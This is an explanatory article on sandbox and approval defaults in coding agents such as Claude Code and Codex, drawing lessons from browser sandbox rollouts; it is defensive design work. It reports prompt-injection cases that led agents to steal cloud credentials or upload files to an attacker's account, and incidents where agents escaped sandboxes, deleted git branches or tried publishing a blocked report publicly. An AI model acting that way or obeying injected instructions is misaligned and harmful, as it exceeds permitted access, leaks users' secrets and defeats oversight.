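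Chromium normally gives its lowest severity rating, Low, to a bug that only makes the sandbox less effective. The rating fits the immediate harm, but it can give developers little reason to fix a weak setting quickly until someone demonstrates a complete escape. At Mozilla, Baumstark's report had a high rating from the start, yet the fix stalled until Forshaw supplied a working attack.

A partial rollout does not lower these ratings, because the list of unsandboxed processes that Chromium uses for them doesn't reflect partial rollouts. Even a full launch of the network sandbox on Windows would leave the network service unsandboxed on Linux and Android. Bugs in code shared by all three platforms would keep the higher rating, and only Windows-specific bugs could receive a lower one.

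## Which sandbox defaults coding agents ship and what breaks under them

A terminal coding agent does much of its work through shell commands, such as installing packages, running tests and committing changes to git. These commands run under the user's account, so without a sandbox they can read the user's SSH keys, change the user's files and connect to any server.

An attacker may be able to gain this access just by hiding instructions in a web page or source file that make the model run a harmful command. This technique, known as prompt injection, doesn't need a memory error like the ones browser exploits depend on. Agents also do harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to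 an internal computing cluster.

An agent's maker sets defaults for two separate controls. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask before acting, and a sandbox determines what a running command can read, write and reach. These sandboxes use some of the same operating-system features as browser sandboxes, including Seatbelt on macOS and namespaces on Linux.

### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

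OpenAI's Codex agent runs with its sandbox on by default, but Anthropic's Claude Code does not. The table follows Anthropic's documentation of 21 October 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of 7 June 2026. The entry on what Codex commands can read comes from *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, a blog post of 31 August by Vaughan (2026).

| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, June 2026 |
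|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Reading | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Anywhere (August) |
| Writing | Working directory, a temporary folder and directories the user has added | Workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | Only through a proxy, with no hosts allowed at first | Off |
| After a denial | Asks about a new host; may retry a failed command outside the sandbox | Asks for approval to go beyond the sandbox |
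| If the sandbox cannot start | Runs commands without it | Warns the user; sandboxed commands fail |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Own Windows sandbox |

The Claude Code entries on reading, writing and network access apply only after the user turns the sandbox on. Codex's default depends on the folder. It recommends write access to the workspace for folders under version control and read-only access for others, and it may start as read-only until the user marks the folder as trusted.

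Both sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading, as Firefox's Linux level 2 did. They also restrict the network, so a command that reads an SSH key can't easily send it to a stranger.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow permission rules instead. So do MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) and hooks (commands the user sets to run at certain moments). A sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop the agent from opening that file with its built-in reader.

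Both products also protect some files inside the folders that commands can write to. In Codex, the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders are read-only, so a `git commit` presumably needs approval. Claude Code protects its own settings, shell startup files and git hooks, among others. A sandboxed command that could edit these files might plant instructions that later run with the user's full permissions.

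### Defaults that have changed

The makers have changed these defaults often since the autumn of 2025:

| Date | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| By October 2025 | Codex | Automatic work in the current folder; approval for other folders and the network |
| 20 October 2025 | Claude Code | Optional sandbox launched as a research preview |
| March 2026 | Codex 0.115.0 | New mechanism for the Linux sandbox |
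| Between June and October 2026 | Claude Code | Documentation adds a temporary folder to the places commands can write |
| 14 August 2026 | Claude Code | Automated approval by default on some plans |
| 20 August 2026 | Codex 0.149.0 | Strictest approval policy removed |
| By 31 August 2026 | Codex 0.150.0 | Paths the sandbox cannot check become blocked on Linux and Windows |

The first entry comes from OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025). The description of Claude Code as of June comes from Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, which listed only the working directory as writable.

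Until August, Claude Code required the user's approval by default for most commands and file changes. In the new default, auto mode, a second model checks each action that could do real damage and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this first applied to new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while companies on Enterprise plans still had to opt in. The sandbox stayed off by default, so most of these users rely on a model to block dangerous commands, with no operating-system limits unless they add them.

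OpenAI loosened one control in Codex and tightened the other. It removed the `untrusted` approval policy, under which Codex prompted the user before any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. Under its replacement, `on-request`, Codex prompts only when the agent wants to go beyond the sandbox. Version 0.149.0 won't start a session that still uses the old setting. Vaughan suggests that teams who want a person to check particular commands write rules for them, such as one that requires approval before every `git push`.

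The change to unchecked paths is less certain. Vaughan cites another blog for it, and he says the Linux sandbox uses Landlock, a kernel feature that OpenAI had replaced as the default five months earlier. He expects the update to break some automated jobs that relied on the old gap without their owners knowing, for instance by reading from a network drive.

### How often users approve

Anthropic justifies both auto mode and the sandbox partly by how often users accept permission prompts. It reported a rate of 93 percent in its article on how it built auto mode, and a newer figure of 97 percent in August 2026. It did not publish the sample behind either number, so the difference may not be a trend.

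An approval rate does not show whether users read the prompts or how many approved commands were dangerous. If nearly all commands are harmless, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they pay attention to some dialogs.

Anthropic tested attention more directly in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had less to lose because the project wasn't theirs, so developers protecting their own files might do better. The study didn't test the sandbox.

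The main figure for Claude Code's sandbox comes from its launch announcement, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which states that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in internal use. The reduction is plausible, because Claude Code can approve sandboxed commands automatically. But Anthropic did not explain how it counted the prompts, which employees it included or how long it measured. Fewer prompts alone don't show that an agent is safe, since an agent that never asked for permission would have none. The figure also doesn't measure how often commands failed inside the sandbox, how often they then ran outside it, or whether the sandbox prevented any harm.

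According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

### Commands that need the network

Package managers download code, so a sandbox without network access blocks them. In Codex, the user can approve the single command or set `network_access = true`. That setting alone gives commands unrestricted internet access. To limit them to listed hosts, the user also has to turn on `network_proxy`, which is off by default.

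OpenAI's cloud version of Codex instead installs the project's dependencies in a setup phase with network access, and then the agent starts work offline. OpenAI also removes any configured secrets before the agent starts. Browser processes follow the same order at start-up, doing the work that needs access before the restrictions apply. This approach works less well if the agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another package.

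In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested hostname against the user's list. If the host is new, Claude Code asks the user or, in auto mode, has the reviewing model decide. Programs such as npm and curl read their proxy settings from environment variables, so they work once the host they need is on the list.

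Plain `ssh` and most database clients ignore these settings and try to connect directly. The sandbox blocks direct connections, so these programs fail even when the user has allowed the host. The error may be "Could not resolve host", which looks like a network fault or a misspelled name. Anthropic recommends running the affected script outside the sandbox and requiring approval each time, because the agent may be able to edit the script before it runs.

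The proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program could use this to reach a host that isn't on the list. Allowing a large site such as github.com also gives an attacker somewhere to upload stolen files.

### Tools that fail inside the sandbox

Anthropic documents a long list of other failures in Claude Code's sandbox. Some of the remedies cost nothing in security, while others give the tool all of the user's rights:

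| What fails | Cause | Remedy | What the remedy opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jest`, a test runner | Its file watcher, watchman, doesn't work in the sandbox | Run `jest --no-watchman` | Nothing |
| Copying to the clipboard | The copying tool may not reach the clipboard | Use Claude Code's `/copy` command | Nothing |
| git over SSH on macOS | git cannot authenticate to the proxy | Use HTTPS instead | Nothing further, but git needs a token |
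| `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` on macOS | Certificate checks may fail under Seatbelt | Run them outside the sandbox | The user's full access, including stored logins |
| `docker` | Incompatible with the sandbox | Run only the needed Docker commands outside it | The user's full access for those commands |
| Connecting to a local server on macOS | The sandbox blocks direct local connections | Set `allowLocalBinding` | Every service on the machine's local ports |
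| `open` and `osascript` on macOS | The sandbox blocks messages between applications | Set `allowAppleEvents` | Starting other programs outside the sandbox |

Letting only `docker compose` run outside the sandbox can still give an agent broad access. The command follows instructions in a file that normally sits in the project folder, where the agent can write, so the agent could edit the file from inside the sandbox and then run the command outside it. Giving sandboxed commands access to Docker's socket is no safer. Anthropic equates that with access to the whole machine.

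`git merge` and `git checkout` also fail with "unable to unlink old" if they have to replace a protected file. The user can run the command in another terminal instead. On Linux, Claude Code protects a settings file that doesn't exist yet by putting an empty, read-only file in its place while a command runs. If something kills the session before the command finishes, the empty file stays behind, and Claude Code can no longer save the user's permission choices there. Anthropic added a check that lists these leftover files so users can delete them.

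Other companies' tools may also need access that the agent's maker didn't foresee. In *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, a developer reported that the compiler for the Mojo language crashed under Codex's default settings. It crashed because the sandbox blocked it from reading the processor's cache sizes, though the crash appeared to come from Mojo's crash reporter. The developer moved the report to Mojo's own bug tracker, since a compiler could reasonably continue without this information.

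### When the sandbox cannot start

Seatbelt comes with macOS. On Linux, both agents use bubblewrap, a program that starts other programs inside namespaces. Claude Code also needs `socat`, which carries network traffic to the proxy. These packages are missing on some Linux machines and installed but blocked on others.

Ubuntu causes most of the documented failures. Since version 23.10, it has restricted how ordinary programs create user namespaces, because attackers have used these namespaces to exploit kernel flaws. AppArmor, Ubuntu's system for limiting what programs may do, enforces the restriction, and each exempt program needs its own profile. Browsers had this problem before the agents did. Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various third-party applications* records that Ubuntu added profiles for Edge, Opera, Brave, Vivaldi and the editor VS Code. Chromium still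 tells people who run its developer builds to turn off the restriction, either for one program or for the whole machine.

For Claude Code on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, Anthropic provides a short AppArmor profile that exempts only bubblewrap from Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation of May 2026 tells Codex users on Ubuntu 24.04 to copy and load a profile from Ubuntu's extra packages, which version 25.04 already includes. If loading the profile doesn't help, OpenAI suggests disabling the restriction for every program on the machine. The Ubuntu release notes, quoted on the edubuntu-bugs mailing list, warn that this removes the protection against kernel exploits that abuse user namespaces.

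The four agents with documented failures respond in different ways:

| Agent | Date or version | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | October 2026 | Runs commands without a sandbox, unless a setting makes it exit |
| Codex | April and May 2026 | Warns at start-up; commands that need the sandbox fail |
| Cursor | Version 2.5.26 | Shows a message and continues without a sandbox |
| Google's Antigravity | Around version 2.1.1 | Cannot run commands and asks the user to run them |

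The evidence on the last two is thinner because it comes from users' reports on the makers' forums. In *Terminal sandbox fails on first start in 2.5.26*, a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that the sandbox had stopped working on Ubuntu after an update. A member of Cursor's team responded to a related report, *AppArmor cursor-sandbox profile incomplete on Linux*, saying the company knew about the problem but had no date for a fix. He suggested keeping a user's workaround or turning off Ubuntu's restriction. In *Linux sandbox: agent unable to run commands*, a user traced Antigravity's failure to its sandboxed mode, which could not start on Ubuntu 24.04.

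A user who misses Cursor's message, or starts Claude Code without the required packages, may believe the sandbox is on when it isn't. Anthropic therefore suggests testing the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in the home folder. If the file appears and the user hasn't allowed writing there, the sandbox isn't working.

### How Codex changed its Linux sandbox

OpenAI's switch to bubblewrap shows that a new default has to work on many different Linux machines. In November 2025, Codex used Landlock to restrict files and seccomp to block the network, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). It also used namespaces. On systems that did not allow Codex to create them, OpenAI's *fix: fallback to Landlock-only when user namespaces unavailable* let it skip one layer of protection and keep the Landlock rules.

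On 11 March 2026, viyatb-oai (2026), in *refactor: make bubblewrap the default Linux sandbox*, made bubblewrap the default and left only one setting for going back to Landlock. At least four kinds of machine then had problems:

- On Ubuntu, the copy of bubblewrap that came with Codex failed, while the system's own copy in `/usr/bin` worked. The same developer, viyatb-oai, in *fix(linux-sandbox): prefer system /usr/bin/bwrap when available*, traced this to Ubuntu's AppArmor profile and made Codex use the system's copy where there was one.
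- Some older distributions had a system copy that didn't understand an option Codex used, so sandboxed commands failed there. Codex now falls back to its own copy in that case, as Bolin explains in *fix: fall back to vendored bubblewrap*.
- Some people shared one settings file between Windows and Linux. If it listed a writable folder that didn't exist on the current machine, every sandboxed command failed. OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026) calls this check "too strict", and Codex has skipped missing folders since 17 March.
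- The first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows, cannot create user namespaces at all. OpenAI ended support for it. OpenAI's *linux sandbox* (2026) replaced the obscure error with a clear message in April.

Going back to Landlock would have solved the problem on older distributions, but Bolin pointed out that doing this for everyone would weaken the default sandbox and break some newer network and file rules. Like Owen at Mozilla, he changed the behavior on the affected machines and kept the stricter default for the rest.

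Containers can also prevent bubblewrap from starting. Anthropic offers a weaker setting for this case, which lets sandboxed commands see information about other processes in the container. OpenAI advises users to make the container the security boundary and run Codex inside it with full access. It recommends this only for trusted code, because a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login.

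### Exceptions, from one folder to everything

Both agents offer exceptions of several sizes:

| What the exception opens | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| One more writable folder | `allowWrite` | `writable_roots` |
| One host | `allowedDomains` | A domain rule, with the network and `network_proxy` on |
| One command | `excludedCommands` | A rule for the start of the command |
| One layer of the sandbox | `filesystem.disabled` | `network_access = true` |
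| Everything | Turning the sandbox off | `danger-full-access` |

Anthropic recommends allowing access to a folder or host before excluding a whole command from the sandbox, much as Mozilla recommends a path exception over a lower sandbox level. Exclusions match only the command's text, so if a user excludes `docker *`, a script that calls Docker still runs in the sandbox and fails. If the agent combines an excluded command with another on one line, the whole line runs in the sandbox unless the exclusions cover both.

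Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read credential files by default, but users can block those files or replace a secret with a placeholder. The command then sends the placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved hosts, so the command can log in to a service without seeing the password. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, using a feature that Anthropic still calls experimental. On macOS, Claude Code blocks such credential files completely.

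Codex's Windows sandbox runs commands on a private desktop by default, as Chromium does with its content processes. OpenAI tells users to turn this off only for compatibility.

### What an organisation can lock

An administrator can require Claude Code's sandbox through managed settings, which take priority over a developer's own. Anthropic's example turns the sandbox on, makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and prevents the agent from retrying commands outside it. With these settings, Claude Code exits on every native Windows machine, so a company has to move developers on those machines to a Linux environment or exempt them.

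Requiring the sandbox this way also limits what a project can change. Claude Code reads some settings from files in the project folder, which may come from a stranger's repository. Without the requirement, these files can exclude commands from the sandbox. Claude Code has ignored such exclusions under a required sandbox since version 2.1.282, and most other repository settings that loosen the sandbox since version 2.1.285. It never lets project settings turn off file restrictions.

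In Codex, an administrator can list the permitted sandbox modes in a file called `requirements.toml`. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company does this for its own staff, permitting the read-only and workspace-writing modes but not full access. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists the same three choices as built-in profiles. OpenAI also sets the network rules centrally and requires approval for unfamiliar hosts. It makes its developers' usual project folder writable in advance to avoid needless denials.

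Claude Code leaves more control to the individual developer. Administrators can reserve the lists of allowed hosts and readable folders for themselves, but they can't stop a developer from using a personal settings file to exclude commands from the sandbox or add writable folders, even when the sandbox is required. Commands that the developer types at Claude Code's own shell prompt also usually run outside the sandbox, with the same rights as in any other terminal.

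## Applying browser rollout practice to an agent's default

Makers who tighten an agent's sandbox risk stopping people's work, as browser developers did each time they removed a permission. Browser developers limited that risk by raising strictness in steps, observing before they enforced, keeping the previous step as a fallback, preferring narrow exceptions, moving work to a trusted helper and removing the opt-out late. An agent maker could adopt all these practices, but would have to build something first for most of them.

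### Raising strictness in steps

An agent's sandbox could have numbered levels like Firefox's. If a build failed after an update, the user and the maker would then know which new rule to suspect. For a terminal agent, the levels might be:

| Level | What it would add to the denials |
|---|---|
| 1 | Writing outside the project and temporary folders; connecting to hosts the user has not approved |
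| 2 | Reading SSH keys and other credential files |
| 3 | Reading the rest of the home folder, apart from the tools and settings that commands need |

Level 1 restricts both network access and file writes because each restriction is weak alone. Anthropic warns that a hijacked agent with free network access can send out the files it reads, and that one that can write anywhere can tamper with the system to regain network access.

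Level 2 should meet little opposition in principle. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But some of them probably use command-line tools that read stored logins, and would notice when those tools failed.

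A maker can also release each level to one audience at a time, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default on some plans before others. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Defaults that users or administrators had pinned did not change, so this kind of rollout does not reach people who have already pinned a looser setting.

### Observing before enforcing

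Browser developers mostly looked for faults in a restriction by enforcing it on a small group of users. Microsoft (2023) described a gentler method for new sign-in rules in its identity service for organisations. For 90 days, the service only logged what each rule would have done, while administrators could adjust the rule or turn it off.

An agent in such a report-only mode would run commands as before and record what the stricter level would have blocked. After a few weeks it could show the user that, for example, the project's tests connect to two hosts and write to one cache folder. The user could approve this access before the new level took effect. The agent's maker could also combine results from many users to find which tools would break most often.

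Applying browser rollout practice to an agent's default requires a way to log a forbidden action without blocking it. The agent's maker also has to decide what data leaves the user's machine, since file paths and host names can reveal a client or an unreleased product.

Report-only mode gives no protection while it lasts, so it suits a new restriction on top of an existing sandbox better than a first sandbox. A harmful command that runs during those weeks could also end up among the suggested exceptions. Once the rule takes effect, the agent may respond to a denial by trying commands that never appeared in the log, because the rule blocked nothing while the log was being recorded.

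### Keeping the previous level as a fallback

An agent could retry a failed command at the previous sandbox level, as Owen asked Firefox's testers to do. If the command then works, the new restriction caused the failure. If it still fails, the agent can return to the stricter level and look for another cause.

Falling back one sandbox level would leave most restrictions in place, unlike Claude Code's retry, which runs with no sandbox. But the maker would have to keep testing two levels on every platform. The fallback should expire when the session ends, so that the user doesn't stay on the old level long after the maker has fixed the fault. It should also require the user's approval, because a malicious script could fail on purpose to get a looser sandbox.

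Auto mode has a different fallback. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action after three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, are blocked. The work can continue, but the user may have stopped reading the prompts.

### Writing narrow exceptions

Users seem to prefer limited permissions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3 percent of respondents were more willing to grant access with a clear boundary, and 82.2 percent in an isolated environment.

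An exception for a host permits everything that anyone can do through that host, so it can be broader than it looks. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could connect to Anthropic's own servers because it needs them to function. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained an attacker's account key and instructions to upload other files with it. The network proxy let the files through to the attacker's account because the host was approved. Anthropic then made the proxy check which account a request used as well as where it was going.

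Rules that users write themselves may also be unreliable. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants had written in advance stopped less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review them. An agent's maker could therefore supply tested exceptions for common tools, as Mozilla did for fonts, so that users write only the unusual ones.

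The agent should be able to reject an exception that effectively turns the sandbox off. Auto mode already ignores approval rules that let an interpreter such as Python run anything. It leaves the user's settings file unchanged, and the rules apply again in other modes.

Repeated approval is a poor basis for a permanent exception. A third of the surveyed practitioners said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues advise against treating a run of approvals as a stable preference. An exception could last for one task unless the user chooses to keep it.

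### Moving work to a trusted helper

Firefox's content processes send text to the parent process, which finds the line breaks. An agent can likewise hand a task such as pushing code to a remote repository to a process outside its sandbox. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains only a limited credential. Anthropic says a proxy outside the sandbox checks this credential and the contents of the git request, including whether it pushes to the permitted branch. The proxy then adds the real login and forwards the request to GitHub. The real login never enters the sandbox, so an attacker inside cannot steal it.

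A helper might also handle package installation, if it accepted only package names and versions and fetched the packages from a known registry. But a package can run its own code during installation, and that code would still have to run inside the sandbox. Docker is harder to handle through a helper, because a request to start a container can give that container access to almost any folder.

The helper itself becomes a target. Anthropic found that the established sandbox components in its products held up but its own proxy failed. In browsers, when the content process had a strict token, attackers likewise escaped through the parent process's message-handling code.

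### Closing the opt-out later

Mozilla removed most of Firefox's opt-out on Windows only after years of fixing what the sandbox broke. An agent maker could start by ending automatic requests to run a failed command outside the sandbox. It could then set a minimum sandbox level and leave a command-line option that disables the sandbox for one session. Claude Code already offers the first step as an optional setting.

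Firefox had a minimum sandbox level partly because someone might trick users into turning the sandbox off. Users of coding agents can be tricked too. In a test at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. A sandbox that blocked either step would have stopped the theft, unless the email had also persuaded the employee to disable it.

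Before removing the opt-out, the maker needs to know why people still use it. Otherwise some of them will move to a less restricted agent or run the agent's commands by hand. Microsoft successfully removed an opt-out when it required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by phone, for all consumer accounts. It gave people 60 days to comply before blocking their sign-ins. Microsoft reports that account hacking fell by more than 80 percent and that customer retention improved, contrary to its own teams' predictions. But Microsoft controlled the whole sign-in process, while an agent maker doesn't control the tools that a sandbox might break.

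When to remove the opt-out also depends on the users. Anthropic ran Cowork in a virtual machine with no way to grant exceptions, because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't report the problem. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the user outside the machine and kept code execution inside. If a sandbox has no opt-out, the agent needs a way to communicate with the user when the sandbox fails.

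### The case for a permissive default

The best argument for a permissive default is that people keep a sandbox they rarely notice. A user whose build fails on the first day may disable the whole sandbox and never turn it back on. A looser sandbox might have protected that user from some attacks for years, and its maker could have tightened it in the meantime. Chromium's developers followed this reasoning when they released a loose sandbox for the audio service and planned to improve it later.

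People who use agents are willing to remove controls that slow them down. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point skipped permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Both examples concern prompts, and developers might more readily tolerate a sandbox that reduces them, but an agent's maker still can't assume developers will put up with friction.

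User Account Control (UAC) arrived with Windows Vista and asked for approval before programs made system-wide changes. Microsoft's *User Account Control UAC quick update* explains that the company loosened this default in Windows 7, showing fewer notifications, after customers asked for a better balance.

### The case for a strict default

Most people never change a default, so few of them get a protection they have to turn on. In 2018, Microsoft made multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, free for all organisations. A year later, only 1.8 percent of users had it. Microsoft then turned it on by default for new organisations, and more than 80 percent of them left it on. The two figures are not directly comparable because one counts users and the other counts organisations, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

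Permissive habits are also hard to undo. Most Windows users once had administrator accounts, so programmers came to assume that their software could change anything on the machine. Microsoft's *User Account Control* notes that programs often depended on these rights unintentionally. Much of that software failed under a limited account. If agents run without a sandbox for years, build scripts and extensions will depend on open access in the same way. By mid-2026, the share of Claude Code users with their own shell approval rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

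A strict default can push other companies to fix their software. OSnews' *Rethinking User Account Control* describes UAC as a way to pressure software makers into supporting limited accounts, and reports that it was working. A sandbox that most users leave off doesn't put that pressure on makers of developer tools.

### How often people keep a security default

No maker of a coding agent appears to have published how many users turn its sandbox off. The closest figures come from other Microsoft products:

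| Default | Share who kept it | What it cost the user |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor sign-in, new organisations | Over 80% | An extra step at sign-in |
| Multifactor sign-in, existing organisations | Over 94% | An extra step at sign-in |
| UAC in Windows Vista, late 2007 | On in 88% of consumer sessions | Approval prompts |
| Windows 10 S, early 2018 | 60% | Programs from outside Microsoft's store |

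The UAC figure comes from nine million sessions. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reported it in reply to a magazine editor who had claimed that most users turned UAC off almost immediately. The share of consumers with UAC enabled had risen from 84 percent. Complaints about a default are therefore a poor guide to how many people disable it.

Windows 10 S is the closest match to a strict agent sandbox, because it stopped people from running programs they wanted and let them leave for free. Thurrott's *Windows 10 S is Dead, Long Live S Mode*, citing internal Microsoft documents, reports that 60 percent of those who left did so within 24 hours. That means about a quarter of all users left within a day. Among those who stayed for a week, 83 percent remained. These figures cover only cheaper computers, whose owners may have needed fewer programs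 than a developer does.

For an agent maker, this suggests that the first session matters most, and that common package managers and test runners should work in the sandbox from the start. But users may keep moving to looser settings. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions and grant it more autonomy with experience. Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they have partly replaced approval with interruption as a way of supervising it.

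### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula combines the two arguments. Effective protection is the share of harmful actions that the sandbox blocks, multiplied by the share of users who keep it on. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Default | Harmful actions blocked | Users who opt out | Effective protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 40% | 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% |
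| Permissive | 70% | 5% | 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% |

The permissive default protects more here, although its sandbox is weaker. The strict default would match it if 0.665 ÷ 0.95 = 70 percent of users kept it on, and would protect more if fewer than 30 percent opted out. The permissive default's protection cannot exceed 70 percent, even if nobody opts out.

The result depends heavily on how much protection the strict setting adds. If it blocked only 80 percent of harmful actions, it would be the better default only if fewer than about 17 percent of users opted out. Of the Microsoft defaults above, only Windows 10 S had an opt-out rate over 30 percent. A strict sandbox's opt-out rate could therefore be above or below the break-even point, depending on whether the sandbox feels to users more like an extra sign-in step or like losing programs.

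Narrow exceptions can change the outcome. Suppose that three-quarters of the people who would have opted out of the strict default add an exception instead, and that their sandbox still blocks 85 percent of harmful actions:

- 60 percent of users keep the full sandbox, which contributes 0.60 × 0.95 = 57 points.
- 30 percent use an exception, which contributes 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5 points.
- 10 percent opt out and contribute nothing.

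Effective protection rises to 82.5 percent. The strict default would overtake the permissive one if only about 28 percent of those who would otherwise opt out chose an exception instead. But the exceptions have to be narrow. If a sandbox with exceptions blocked only 20 percent of harmful actions, effective protection under the strict default would reach just 65 percent, even if nobody opted out completely.

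The formula treats people who opt out as average users, which they may not be. Developers who work with Docker and cloud servers are more likely to be blocked by the sandbox and also have more valuable credentials to lose. Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reports that nearly 23 percent of the PCs Microsoft found infected with dangerous kinds of malware on one day had UAC disabled. This could mean that people who disable a protection face more danger, but some of the malware may itself have turned UAC off.

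It also assumes that people who opt out have no protection. Some will run the agent in a container or rely on auto mode. Microsoft says some organisations leave its default in order to apply stricter rules.

The formula counts all harmful actions equally, so deleting a scratch file matters as much as stealing a signing key. The permissive sandbox's 70 percent could therefore understate its value if it stops the worst actions. The formula also leaves out the legitimate work that a strict sandbox blocks.

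A sandbox can also change how carefully people watch the agent. Three of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they were less attentive in a controlled environment. That is reasonable if the sandbox is strict, but users of a permissive one may stop checking for actions it doesn't block.

### Where agents differ from browsers

Mozilla could rewrite Firefox's drawing code to work without the Windows calls it wanted to block. A coding agent runs whatever compilers, test runners and scripts a project uses, and the agent's developers can rewrite almost none of them. The tools' maintainers may see no reason to support someone else's sandbox, so agent developers can expect to depend on exceptions for longer than browser developers did.

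The agent can make up for some of this by adding an option to a command, choosing another package source or editing a build script so that it works in the sandbox. A browser can't adapt a graphics driver like this. The agent's changes to a shared project also affect colleagues who don't use the agent, so the user should approve them.

Browser developers also have clearer signs that a restriction has broken something. A browser crash is unusual, and the crash report can include the sandbox level. Commands in a coding session routinely fail, often because the code is wrong. To count failures caused by the sandbox, an agent has to record the sandbox's denial as well as the command's error message.

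Agent makers have many users to learn from. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people over about six months. But sessions contain private code, and when Anthropic looked for harmful actions, it examined only sessions from accounts whose holders had agreed to the use of their data. Those accounts may not represent the companies with the strictest rules and the most unusual tools. Browser developers had the same gap, and their hardest faults often came from office computers.

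When a sandbox denies a call, ordinary browser code follows the error handling its programmers wrote, while an agent can read the error and look for another way to finish the task. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that more capable models are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

An agent's workaround can be worse than the action that was blocked. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says auto mode stopped the attempt. A stricter sandbox denies more actions, so it may also lead to more workarounds, and an agent's maker will miss them if it tests only whether the sandbox blocks the original command.

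The agent therefore needs to be told what a denial rules out. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. A sandbox could report that one download server is blocked but another is allowed, or that the data must not leave the machine by any route. After several denied attempts at the same goal, the agent could stop and ask the user.

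An agent's ability to explain a failure is also its main advantage over a browser. Firefox users saw missing text and needed an engineer to trace it to a font folder. An agent could tell the user that the tests need to write to one cache folder, and offer an exception for that folder alone. That would be much easier than using Firefox's preferences, which require the user to read a log and type in a path.

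But the explanation comes from a model that an attacker may have influenced. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get a command past it. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6 percent of users doubted that agents always did what they claimed. The sandbox should therefore supply the facts in the request, such as the exact path, the host and the program requesting access. The model can add a reason for the request, clearly labeled as coming from the model.
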